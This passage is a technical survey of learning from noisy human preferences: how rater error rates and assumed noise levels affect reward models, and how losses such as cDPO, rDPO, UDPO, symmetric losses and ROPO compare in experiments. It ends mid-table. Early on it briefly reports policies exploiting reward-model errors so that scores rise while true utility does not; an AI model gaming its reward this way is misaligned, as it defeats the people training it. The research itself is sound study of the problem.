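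In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues treated a strong reward model's scores as the true utility and trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters as the policy. They made five reward models by varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy. A sixth kept the true ranking but shrank the gaps between scores. They put all the scores on the same scale before measuring their variance.

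| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on replies from the original dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True utility | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

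Training on the compressed reward model raised true utility much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the true utility. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner than those from the true utility, and could reverse as the policy exploited the models' errors.

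After one pass, the increase in true utility had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own replies. Both correlations come from only about half a dozen reward models, and the negative one depends heavily on the artificial compressed model. Among the five ordinary models, accuracy on the policy's replies rose with variance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against testing reward models on other models' replies than for preferring inaccurate reward models.

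A reward model with high variance can also give poor results. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy tested. Training with it raised the scores it gave more than training with the others raised theirs, but true utility did not rise to match. Accuracy also matters more for other uses of a reward model, such as generating many replies and keeping the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters there, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always best.

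### Whether noisier raters would help

In the reward-model experiments, Chen, Zhu and colleagues varied the length of training, and Razin and colleagues varied the source of the pairs and the spacing of the scores. Their results show that accuracy is an incomplete measure of a reward model, but they do not show that raters' mistakes are useful, because neither set of experiments varied the raters' error rate. Li and colleagues' tests, in which an agent learned faster with a small vision-language model, do not show this either, because the models also differed in which pairs they got wrong.

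Rater errors are unlikely to produce the useful kind of variance. Uniform flips shrink the gaps between scores. With limited data, they also add random errors to the scores, which increase the variance without pointing the policy towards better replies. For the simple policy above with K equally likely replies, average utility initially rises at a rate of

(covariance between score and utility) / K.

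Random errors unrelated to utility leave this covariance unchanged on average. If the developer then rescales the scores to a fixed variance, the covariance falls and training slows. This fits another result from Razin and colleagues, in which an average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain in utility, higher than either had alone.

The evidence that noise itself can help is about estimating sizes. Davenport and colleagues changed only the amount of noise in their simulations, and a moderate amount gave better estimates than almost none. Noise can help preference comparisons in the same way only if errors become rarer as the gap between the two options grows, in a way the learner can model. Even then, few developers would gain by making their raters less accurate, because most of the human error rates estimated earlier are already above 8%, the rate at which an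 answer is most informative about the size of a typical gap.

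## What noise level the learner should assume

Suppose a learner is weighing two hypotheses about what a rater wants. Of the rater's ten answers, seven fit the first hypothesis and three fit the second. If the learner assumes uniform flips at an error rate of ε̂, each answer multiplies the odds of the hypothesis it fits by (1−ε̂)/ε̂. Three answers on each side cancel out, so from even starting odds the first hypothesis ends up ahead by

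((1−ε̂)/ε̂)⁴ to 1.

An assumed error rate of 30% gives odds of about 30 to 1 in favor of the first hypothesis, and one of 5% gives about 130,000 to 1. If the true error rate is 30%, the second hypothesis is correct in about one of every 31 such splits. A learner that assumes 5% is then wrong as often as one that assumes 30%, but is almost certain it is right.

Both learners pick the first hypothesis, because the majority wins at any assumed error rate below 50%. The assumed rate affects the decision when the learner also has other evidence. If earlier evidence favoured the second hypothesis by 1,000 to 1, the ten answers would outweigh it at an assumed rate of 5% but not at 30%.

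The assumed error rate also determines when a learner stops asking. A learner that stops once the odds reach 100 to 1 needs a lead of six answers if it assumes 30% errors, but only two if it assumes 5%.

| True error rate | Assumed error rate | Average number of comparisons | Chance of the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 2.2 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 30% | 6.7 | almost zero |
| 30% | 30% | 14.8 | 0.6% |
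| 30% | 5% | 3.4 | 16% |

In this case, assuming too much noise triples the number of comparisons the learner uses, while assuming too little raises its error rate from the intended 1% to 16%.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the learner assumes a value of β, written β̂ here. The learner can infer only the product βΔ from comparisons, so a reward model that is free to rescale its scores can cancel any change in β̂. β̂ matters if the learner has prior beliefs about the size of the utilities or combines comparisons with another kind of feedback.

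### Fitting the level to a known reward

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measured how much a wrong β̂ harms learning. They used comparisons, demonstrations (a person steers the robot) and emergency stops (the person chooses when to halt it). Earlier learners had often left β̂ out of the formula, which set it to 1 for every kind of feedback.

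Their alternative begins with a calibration step. The experimenter gives the person a known reward function, asks for feedback as if it were the person's own, and finds the β̂ that makes this feedback most probable. For comparisons, this means maximising

Σ log σ(β̂·gᵢ),

where gᵢ is the known gap on pair i, counted as negative if the person chose the worse option. The calibration used four randomly chosen reward functions, with five pieces of feedback on each.

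The simulations used a 10-by-10 grid of coloured squares. A reward function gave each of four colours a value, and these values formed a vector of length one, which fixed the scale. After calibration, the learner received five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward function and updated the probabilities of 1,000 candidate functions. Ghosal and colleagues then measured the regret of the best policy for the average candidate. Regret was 0 if that policy did as well as the best policy for the true reward and 1 if it did no better than random movement.

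When the simulated people followed the Bradley–Terry model or its equivalent for other feedback, the learner did almost as well with the fitted β̂ as with the true β. With β̂ set to 1, it did much worse when people were noisier than β = 1 implies, but regret barely rose when they were more reliable.

Fitting β̂ also helped with some consistent biases that the model doesn't describe, such as short-sightedness and paying too much attention to the most intense moments. With demonstrations from a simulated person who had both biases, regret was 0.37 at β̂ = 1, 0.11 with the fitted value and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. Fitting did not help when simulated people were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen next. The best β̂ then varied from one reward function to another, and in extreme cases every candidate reward fitted the behaviour about equally badly.

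Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people on the same kind of grid. Each person gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. The researchers fitted β̂ on four functions and tested the learner on the fifth, which gave 35 trials. They deliberately made demonstrations hard by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding if the person did not react. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how many steps each route spent on each colour.

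Fitting β̂ reduced regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02), and the effect was clearest when the learner chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), where people made few mistakes. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so the p-values are too low if the tests treated the trials as independent. The study is good evidence for fitting β̂ when feedback is difficult, but its evidence that fitting β̂ helps with comparisons alone comes from simulations.

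### Why trusting the rater too much costs more

Ghosal and colleagues advise developers who cannot estimate β well to err on the low side, and they support this advice with three propositions.

Even if the rater never errs, a low β̂ can do harm, because a wrong reward function can fit the comparisons better than the true one. Suppose red squares are worth 0.8 and blue squares 0.6, and the rater correctly prefers a red square to a blue one. With β̂ = 1, this answer has a probability of 55% under the true reward, but 73% under a rival in which red is worth 1 and blue 0. According to one proof, the true reward fits an error-free rater's answers as well as any other at every β̂, but the proof omits the effect of the rejected option on the probability. A correct answer does always have a probability of at least 50% under the true reward, so a single answer can at most double a rival's odds relative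 to the true reward.

Another proposition is that the learner becomes more confident as β̂ rises. At β̂ = 0, every candidate keeps its starting probability whatever the rater answers. As β̂ grows without limit, the learner keeps only the candidates under which the rater's choice was best.

The third covers mistakes. If the rater picks an option that is worse by Δ, the probability of that answer under the true reward is at most exp(−β̂Δ), which falls exponentially as β̂ rises. Suppose the rater makes a mistake on a pair with a gap of 2, and a rival hypothesis treats all such pairs as ties. Making up for the mistake takes three correct answers on similar pairs if β̂ = 1, and 14 if β̂ = 5.

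*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* contains a similar result for a learner that asks yes-or-no questions to find the true hypothesis in a finite set. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) uses the same update as the opening example. Suppose a rival hypothesis predicts the opposite answer to the true one. If the true error rate is ε, one answer multiplies the rival's odds against the truth by an average of

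(1−ε)·ε̂/(1−ε̂) + ε·(1−ε̂)/ε̂.

This factor is 1 when the assumed rate ε̂ equals the true rate ε. It is below 1 when the assumed rate is between the true rate and 50%, and above 1 when the assumed rate is below the true rate. With a true rate of 30% and an assumed rate of 5%, it is 5.7. The paper proves that the chance of picking a wrong hypothesis falls exponentially if ε̂ is above ε and the questions meet certain conditions.

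The factor is lowest at an assumed rate of 25% when the true rate is 10%, and at about 40% when the true rate is 30%. But the factor is an average, and a few runs with several early mistakes can account for most of it. A developer who knows the true rate should still use it, because it gives the most accurate probabilities. The result supports adding a safety margin to the assumed rate only when the true rate is uncertain.

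Assuming much more noise than the rater has wastes comparisons. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) describes an earlier method by Karp and Kleinberg that updates as if the rater's edge over chance were about 30% of its true value. The paper finds that constant factors make this method slower than repeating each question at any reasonable problem size, though the small updates may be only part of the reason.

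Underestimating β can also distort the learned utilities even if the policy is good. Ghosal and colleagues found that setting β̂ too low increased the squared error in the four colour values but left regret about the same. This is probably because a cautious learner averages over many candidates, which shrinks the values towards zero without changing which route is best. The shrinkage would matter to a learner that has to weigh the learned values against a known cost, such as that of a longer robot run.

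A wrong β̂ may also explain part of the loss that Chan and colleagues found when their learner treated consistent biases as random noise. The learner assumed β̂ = 10, which describes a nearly perfect person when the gaps are around 1. In the grid experiments with short-sighted people, raising β̂ from 1 to 5 made the results worse and lowering it to 0.5 made them better, so a lower β̂ might have reduced that loss.

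No single noise level protects against every bias. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) proves that a small bias, if chosen adversarially, can cause an arbitrarily large error in the learned reward. It also gives conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Under those conditions, a slightly wrong noise level does limited damage, and improving the estimate is worthwhile even if it never becomes exact.

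### When the assumed level changes the questions

In most of these experiments, the noise level the learner assumed could not affect which questions the rater received. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) studied a learner that chooses one new behaviour to demonstrate at each step. The rater then says whether this behaviour is better than the best one so far.

In one noise model, the rater is always right when the utility gap between two options is larger than a threshold δ. Below the threshold, the probability of choosing the better option rises linearly from 50% at a tie to 100% at δ. The learner doesn't know δ, so it treats δ as a new random draw between 0 and a maximum M for every answer. If it assumed one fixed threshold, a single large mistake could stop it from ever finding the right utility function.

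Averaging over δ gives the probability of an answer under a candidate utility function w. If z is the gap in favour of the option the rater chose, the probability is

½ + (z/2M) · (1 + ln(M/|z|)),

with z cut off at M and −M. A tie has a probability of ½. Starting from equal probabilities, the learner's belief in w after t answers is proportional to the product of these terms over all t answers.

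| Gap as a share of M | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 33% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 75% | 2% |
| 100% or more | 0% |

The gridworld had 25 squares, a goal in one corner and a 50% chance that each move would fail. The simulated rater's noise had a true maximum of M_E, and the learner assumed a maximum of M_A. Akrour and colleagues used values of ¼, ½ and 1 for each, but tested only the six combinations in which M_A was at least as large as M_E. They averaged the results over 21 runs of 60 comparisons each.

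Performance depended mainly on the rater's true reliability and less on the learner's estimate of it. With the most reliable rater (M_E = ¼), a learner that assumed four times too much noise still improved faster than one that correctly assumed M_A = ½ for a rater with M_E = ½. On an easier task, balancing a pole on a cart, the learner needed only about two comparisons for every combination of true and assumed noise.

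The simulated rater also made more mistakes when the learner underestimated its reliability. With M_E = ¼, the error rate was higher at M_A = 1 than at M_A = ¼, even though the rater's noise model was the same. A learner that assumes more noise updates more slowly, so it keeps showing poor behaviours that are hard to tell apart. One that correctly assumes the rater is reliable soon shows more useful pairs, which the rater judges more accurately. Akrour and colleagues write that this happens whatever the rater's true reliability, but they plot error rates at two assumed levels only for the most reliable rater.

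No learner in the experiment trusted the rater too much, so the experiment does not show that learners should trust raters more when unsure. Under this noise model, a rater with M_E = 1 errs 20% of the time on pairs with a gap of ¼. A learner that trusts this rater too much, by assuming M_A = ¼, gives such an error zero probability, so seeing one makes it permanently rule out the true utility function.

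Allowing for rater mistakes helped in an experiment with a real robot. In *Interactive Robot Education*, an earlier paper on the same approach, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag trained a small wheeled robot to drive up to another robot that had its lights on. In one of five runs, the rater's third answer was a mistake, and the learner then gave its highest value to the state of having nothing in sight. It recovered after one more answer.

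### Interpreting answers and choosing questions

The 2014 and 2022 results are compatible. When the answers are already fixed, assuming too much noise mainly makes the learner less confident. When the learner chooses its own questions, assuming too much noise can also make it update too slowly and so ask worse questions.

Assuming the wrong noise level can also change which pair looks most informative. Suppose a learner considers four hypotheses equally likely and can ask about one of two pairs. The close pair splits the hypotheses two against two, with a gap of 0.5 in one direction or the other. The clear pair splits them one against three, with a gap of 3. A learner that assumes β̂ = 10 expects reliable answers on both pairs and picks the close pair for its even split, while one that assumes β̂ = 1 picks the clear pair. The table shows how much information an answer actually gives, where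 one bit is enough to halve the set of hypotheses.

| True β | Learner assumes 1 and asks about the clear pair | Learner assumes 10 and asks about the close pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 10 | 0.81 bits | 0.94 bits |

The learner loses 14% of the information if it underestimates the good rater and over 90% if it overestimates the noisy one. In the second case, it would also put too much weight on a nearly random answer. These figures cover a single question, so they leave out the gradual effect of slow updates that Akrour and colleagues observed.

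The form of noise the learner assumes also affects which pairs it asks raters to compare. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) studies users who prefer whichever item is closer to an ideal point. If the learner assumes a constant noise parameter, it favours pairs of items that are far apart. But people may struggle to compare items that have little in common, and the paper lists other noise models, including one in which the noise parameter decays with distance. A developer whose learner keeps showing raters strange, extreme pairs should check whether the noise model is the cause.

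Ghosal and colleagues tested the two uses of β̂ separately by giving the learner the correct value for choosing questions, for interpreting answers, for both or for neither. In one simulation, the true β was 10 for comparisons, 1 for emergency stops and 0.1 for demonstrations, while the default was 1 for all three. The correct value helped most in choosing questions, because a learner using the default assumed that comparisons were no more reliable than the other two types of feedback.

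In another simulation, the default was 10 and the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. The default learner still mostly asked for demonstrations, which were the most reliable, but it treated the answers as far more reliable than they were, so correcting how it interpreted them mattered most. When the default was too high for everything and comparisons were the most reliable, it mattered to correct both the interpretation and the choice of which feedback to ask for.

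A learner can therefore use two noise levels. It can use the best available estimate to choose questions, which keeps it from wasting comparisons on pairs that are too easy, and a somewhat lower β̂ to interpret the answers. Neither study tested this exact combination, but it addresses the failures that both found.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly have the learner estimate the noise level instead of fixing it in advance. In *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, Chen and Liu (2026) fit a person's noise level together with their utility function, using choices between gambles. They can do this because they fix the utility scale at 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best. In one group of their simulations, which supports estimating the noise, the simulated person was almost guessing, with an error rate of at least 47.5% on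 every pair. A learner that assumed a typical default noise level would have given those choices far too much weight.

Payments can also fix the scale. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) first estimates the product of β and each person's costs from comparisons, then asks about options that come with different payments. Suppose a rater is indifferent between two options, but chooses one of them 73% of the time when $2 is added to it. The $2 has raised the log-odds by 1, so β is 0.5 per dollar. Like the bonuses described earlier, this requires raters whose utility is measured in money.

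The shape of the noise can be uncertain as well as its size. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) includes a learner that assumes only that the noise is a mixture of three bell curves and estimates the mixture along with the preferences. The simulated people have Bradley–Terry noise, which no such mixture matches exactly. Estimating the mixture adds several unknowns, so this approach suits a large set of answers better than a short calibration.

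For language models, a single β̂ can fail whatever its value. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on pairs of answers, one correct and one showing a common reasoning error, such as the gambler's fallacy. The labels favoured the biased answer three times out of four. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model against each reward model.

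With β̂ fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, the language model gave the correct answer less than 2% of the time on the larger of two datasets, down from 42% before training. This is expected under the Bradley–Terry formula, because no positive β̂ turns labels that are wrong 75% of the time into evidence for the right answer.

Horter and colleagues did much better by setting a separate value for each comparison,

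βᵢ = σ(k·(c − Dᵢ)),

where Dᵢ is another model's estimate of the probability that bias influenced the rater's choice. The constants c and k determine where the value starts to fall and how steeply. This raised accuracy to 68%. When half the labels were biased, accuracy was 83% with separate values and 48% with a fixed β̂.

Most of the improvement came from the model that judged the bias. On the 21 types of bias it recognised over 85% of the time, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β̂. On the four types where the model was close to guessing, accuracy rose by at most one point. The method also used correct answers to choose c and k and to reverse the model's verdicts on types of bias it usually got wrong. A developer therefore needs some independent information about which labels are wrong before varying β̂ can help this much. *When Human Preferences Flip*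 (2025) likewise found that estimating a separate flip probability for each comparison worked better than methods that assume one fixed rate.

### Setting the level in practice

The best starting point is an estimate of β from pairs with known answers, but a short calibration of twenty comparisons determines β only to within about a third of its value, even if every pair has the most informative gap. If the rater gets all twenty right, the best-fitting β is infinite, although a rater with a 14% error rate would do so about one time in twenty. Chen and Liu prevent infinite estimates by setting an upper limit on β.

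A learner can allow for uncertainty about the error rate by averaging over possible rates instead of choosing one, much as Akrour and colleagues average over δ. Suppose the rater got 2 of 20 known pairs wrong and then produced the 7–3 split. Assuming a 10% error rate gives odds of about 6,600 to 1. Averaging over all error rates from 0 to 50%, weighted by how well each fits the 30 answers, gives only about 100 to 1, the same as assuming a 24% error rate. With 20 mistakes on 200 known pairs, the average gives about 2,800 to 1, the same as assuming 12%. With no known pairs, it gives 8 to 1.

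This averaging gives a principled way to set the size of the safety margin. If the software accepts only a single error rate, a developer can get a similar effect by setting it well above the estimate after a short calibration and closer to the estimate after a long one. The margin is most useful with a stored dataset, where the learner cannot correct an early mistake through further queries.

The noise model should also include a small rate of random slips on every pair, as Christiano and colleagues did. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model with β̂ = 5, one mistake on a pair with a gap of 2 shifts the odds by a factor of 22,000 towards a hypothesis with the opposite gap. If the model also assumes that 5% of answers are randomly reversed, the same mistake shifts the odds by a factor of at most 19.

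A learner that collects comparisons during training is likely to receive many wrong ones early on, as well as near an optimum, because the first behaviours may all be so poor that the rater has little basis for preferring one. The Bradley–Terry formula accounts for errors on close pairs only if the learner's estimates of the gaps between behaviours are roughly right, and early estimates often aren't. It therefore makes sense to start with a low β̂ and raise it as the learner's predictions improve.

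The learner can check its assumed noise level by predicting each new answer before training on it. Suppose the rater picks the predicted option only 75% of the time on pairs where the learner was 90% confident. The observed log-odds are then 1.1 instead of the predicted 2.2, so the learner should halve the predicted gaps or, equivalently, β̂.

A mismatch like this can arise because the rater is noisy or because the learner's estimate of what the rater wants is wrong. Akrour and colleagues note that their learner cannot distinguish an inconsistent rater from one who consistently judges by another standard. Repeating some of the surprising comparisons helps distinguish these cases. If the rater's answers change, the learner should lower β̂. If they stay the same, the developer should first check whether the rater has misunderstood the task. If the rater has understood it, the learner's utility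 estimates need correcting.

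## Training losses that allow for rater error

DPO does not weigh hypotheses about what the rater wants, so an assumed error rate has to enter through the loss. In the DPO loss given earlier, write z for the expression inside σ, which is b times the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the reply the rater preferred. Then σ(z) is the probability the model gives to the rater's answer, and the loss is

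D(z) = −log σ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)).

If the rater chose the wrong reply, the loss for the correct label would be D(−z). The data don't show which labels are wrong, but the training loss can combine D(z) and D(−z) using an assumed error rate ε̂.

### Adding or subtracting the reversed label

In 2023 Eric Mitchell, one of the researchers who introduced DPO, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO), which mixes in the reversed label:

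(1−ε̂)·D(z) + ε̂·D(−z).

If every label on a certain kind of pair favours the same reply, plain DPO raises z without limit, while cDPO stops where σ(z) = 1−ε̂, or z = ln((1−ε̂)/ε̂). This limit is 2.2 at an assumed error rate ε̂ of 10% and 0.85 at 30%. It prevents complete certainty but is loose when b is small, because the policy's log-odds change by z/b. With b = 0.1, a z of 2.2 still multiplies the odds of the preferred reply by about 3.5 billion.

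cDPO does not undo flips. If raters err on 30% of pairs, plain DPO with unlimited data learns a 70% preference on a pair with an obvious answer. cDPO with the correct ε̂ reverses another 30%, which leaves a preference of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. With b = 0.5, a policy choosing between these two replies would give the better one 66% of the time, compared with 84% under plain DPO.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed label instead. Their loss, rDPO, is

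[ (1−ε̂)·D(z) − ε̂·D(−z) ] / (1−2ε̂).

If ε̂ is correct, the average of the rDPO loss over the rater's possible answers equals the DPO loss on the correct label. For example, if z = 2 for the correct label, the DPO loss on that label is 0.13. With a 30% error rate, the rDPO loss is −1.37 if the rater answers correctly and 3.63 if not, so its average is 0.7 × (−1.37) + 0.3 × 3.63 = 0.13.

The cost of this correction is variance, since neither −1.37 nor 3.63 is close to 0.13. The standard deviation of the rDPO loss on one label is

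|z| · √(ε(1−ε)) / (1−2ε),

which is 0.38 times |z| at a 10% error rate, 1.1 times at 30% and 2.4 times at 40%. Averaging out this variation takes more data. For a simplified policy, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bound requires about 1/(1−2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO on error-free labels, which is the square law again. The correction removes the bias but can't recover the information that the flips destroyed.

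### What a wrong rate does

If the true rate ε differs from ε̂, the average rDPO loss is

[ (1−ε−ε̂)·D(z) + (ε−ε̂)·D(−z) ] / (1−2ε̂).

If the true error rate is 10% and the assumed rate is 30%, the weights on the correct and reversed labels are 1.5 and −0.5. For large z, D(−z) is roughly z, so the negative term makes the loss fall without limit as z grows. Training can keep lowering the loss by raising z on pairs the model already ranks correctly, which moves the model further from its starting point.

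With a true error rate of 30% and an assumed rate of 10%, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The learned preference on an obvious pair then stops at 75%, slightly above the 70% from plain DPO, so the correction is partial but does no harm.

With rDPO, it is therefore riskier to overestimate rater noise than to underestimate it. The opposite is true in Bayesian inference, where assuming too little noise makes the learner overconfident.

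Even the correct rate protects rDPO only on average. A stored pair usually has one label, and on a single label the rDPO loss has no lower limit. Its gradient pushes z upward with strength

1 − σ(z) + ε̂/(1−2ε̂).

In plain DPO, the gradient that raises z, the model's margin in favour of the response labelled as better, shrinks as the model learns the label. In rDPO with an assumed rater error rate of 30%, the size of that gradient never falls below 0.75. Opposing labels on similar pairs normally limit z, but a model that can memorise individual pairs can raise z on all of them at once.

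Early in training, the three losses are nearly equivalent. At z = 0, the push is ½ for DPO, ½ − ε̂ for cDPO and ½/(1−2ε̂) for rDPO, whatever the label. These differ only by a constant factor, which has the same effect as changing the learning rate. The optimisers commonly used for language models cancel most of this factor, so a short training run may give almost the same policy with all three losses.

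### Tests of cDPO and rDPO

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier's score as the true utility. They flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 pairs and gave rDPO the correct flip rate. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 0.99 with rDPO, 0.88 with DPO and 0.83 with cDPO. DPO trained on the original labels also scored 0.99. This is an easy test for rDPO, because the model can hardly make a review too positive.

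The rDPO experiments on human judgements of chatbot replies tried assumed error rates from 10% to 40%, because the true rate was unknown, and 10% gave the best accuracy. The true rate may have been different, since high guesses hurt rDPO's accuracy more than low ones. At the 10% setting, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model improved its win rate over the starting model by 51% with rDPO, 46% with DPO and 39% with cDPO.

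A later experiment found no benefit from rDPO. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for one pass over 20,000 comparisons. They gave rDPO the true flip rate, yet its win rate never differed from DPO's by more than half a point, even with 40% of labels flipped. This may be because the losses are nearly equivalent early in training.

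The evidence for cDPO is also mixed. *When Human Preferences Flip* simulated rater errors that depended on the content of the replies. With a 1-billion-parameter model, cDPO had a higher win rate than DPO at every flip rate, sometimes by more than 20 points. With two larger models, the win rates differed by at most two points. cDPO's label smoothing may help mainly when a model would otherwise overfit.

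### Modelling the flip directly

An assumed rate can also enter inside the logarithm. If the rater has a true preference and then reverses it with probability ε̂, the observed label has probability (1−ε̂)·σ(z) + ε̂·σ(−z), and the loss is

−log[ (1−ε̂)·σ(z) + ε̂·σ(−z) ].

Christiano and colleagues used this form for their reward model in 2017, with an assumed error rate ε̂ of 5%. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues considered it but rejected it because its average differs from the DPO loss on correct labels. This objection is weak, because the same policy can minimize two losses with different averages. With the correct error rate and enough data, this loss leads to the same policy as error-free labels would.

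Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive the same loss, apart from a constant, in a different way. They calculate how flipped preferences distort the best policy under DPO, invert that relationship and substitute it into the loss. They call the result UDPO.

Unlike rDPO's loss, UDPO's loss has a lower limit on every label. A wrong label also has limited influence. At an assumed rater error rate of 30%, a label affects training most when the model gives the rater's answer a probability of about 40%, and the effect fades towards zero as that probability approaches zero.

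The table shows the preference each loss would produce, with unlimited data, on a pair where error-free raters would always agree.

| True rate | Assumed rate | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 30% | 90% | 66% | No lower limit | 100% |
| 30% | 10% | 70% | 66% | 75% | 75% |
| 30% | 30% | 70% | 58% | 100% | 100% |

Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating the error rate is safe for UDPO as long as the estimate stays below 50%. Their proof assumes, as the table does, that error-free raters would all agree. If preferences vary in strength, an overestimate exaggerates them. With a true error rate of 10% and an assumed rate of 30%, UDPO turns a 60% preference into 70% and any preference of 75% or more into certainty. The ranking stays correct, but differences among preferences of 75% or more are lost.

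Wang and colleagues tested UDPO on the Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. They used GPT-5 to compare each trained model's replies with those of the model before preference training. The table shows win rates after they flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels, on top of any errors already in the data. The table includes Dr.DPO, a 2024 method that gives less weight to comparisons the model fits badly.

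| Loss | Dialogue 0% | 20% | 40% | Summaries 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| cDPO | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 | 69.6 | 61.0 | 57.0 |
| rDPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Dr.DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

UDPO came first in four of the six columns, but it never led rDPO by more than three points. The differences from DPO are much larger and harder to interpret. On summaries, rDPO and IPO both beat DPO by 14 points before any labels were flipped, even though IPO, which replaces the logarithm with a squared error, makes no allowance for flips. Errors already in the labels may explain part of this gap, but DPO may also have overfitted or had unsuitable settings. On dialogue with 40% flips, rDPO beat DPO by 15 points, whereas Nishimori and colleagues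 measured a near-zero difference with a model from the same family.

Although Wang and colleagues say their method doesn't need a precise error rate, they still tuned the assumed rate, ε̂. A high ε̂ also weakens training. At 30%, the strongest possible push is 0.21, compared with 1 under DPO. They tested a version that multiplies the loss by a constant to restore the original strength. This version was less sensitive to ε̂ and did about as well.

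### Symmetric losses

Some losses need no error rate at all. Nishimori and colleagues use symmetric losses, for which

ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K

for some constant K. With uniform flips, the average loss is then

(1−ε)·ℓ(z) + ε·ℓ(−z) = (1−2ε)·ℓ(z) + εK.

For some losses, the values at z and −z add up to the same constant for every z, where z measures how strongly the model favors the response the rater chose. If raters' choices are flipped at random with a fixed probability ε below 50%, the flips on average shrink such a loss and add a constant, but they don't change which model has the lowest expected loss. The DPO loss D lacks this property, since D(z) + D(−z) is 1.4 at z = 0 and 5.0 at z = 5.

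The simplest useful example is the sigmoid loss, σ(−z), which is the probability the model gives to the rejected reply being preferred. Its gradient is largest at z = 0 and shrinks in both directions, so a label that strongly contradicts the model has little effect. The model is therefore also slow to correct its own confident mistakes.

A model trained with a symmetric loss learns which of two replies is preferred, but not how strongly. With unlimited data, the sigmoid loss makes the model certain of the preferred reply whether raters choose it 55% or 95% of the time. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a policy trained on the correct order still improves on its starting point, but they don't prove that it does as well as a policy also trained on the strength of each preference.

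One experiment tested the losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit was better. At a 40% flip rate, a reward model trained with the usual loss ranked 58% of test pairs correctly, compared with 69% for the sigmoid loss and 71% for the ramp loss, which is a straight line with flat ends. Symmetry alone does not make a loss good, since a symmetric loss without flat ends reached only 62% at the same flip rate and only 78% with no flips.

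The gains were smaller with the language model. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini preferred its replies to reference replies.

| Loss | HH-RLHF 0% | 20% | 40% | UltraFeedback 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| cDPO | 84.3 | 80.8 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 54.4 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 81.6 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 58.1 | 55.2 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 85.1 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 59.5 |
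| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 60.7 |

With 40% of the preference labels flipped, the sigmoid loss beat DPO by 2.5 points on HH-RLHF and 5.2 on UltraFeedback. About half of that advantage was present without added flips. The figures are averages over ten random seeds, but the seeds varied only the sampling of replies, so they don't show how much the results would vary across training runs.

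### ROPO

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had earlier combined the sigmoid loss with a small share of the DPO loss, which preserves some information about the strength of preferences. In its main experiments, the sigmoid loss had 14 times the weight of the DPO loss.

ROPO also filters the data between rounds of training, much as RIME does in control tasks. It drops the 20% of comparisons with the largest loss, then has the model write new replies to the prompts from those comparisons. It treats each new reply as worse than both original replies and adds to the data whichever of the resulting comparisons has the smallest loss.

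With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, Liang and colleagues measured what each part contributed to the win rate.

| Method | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
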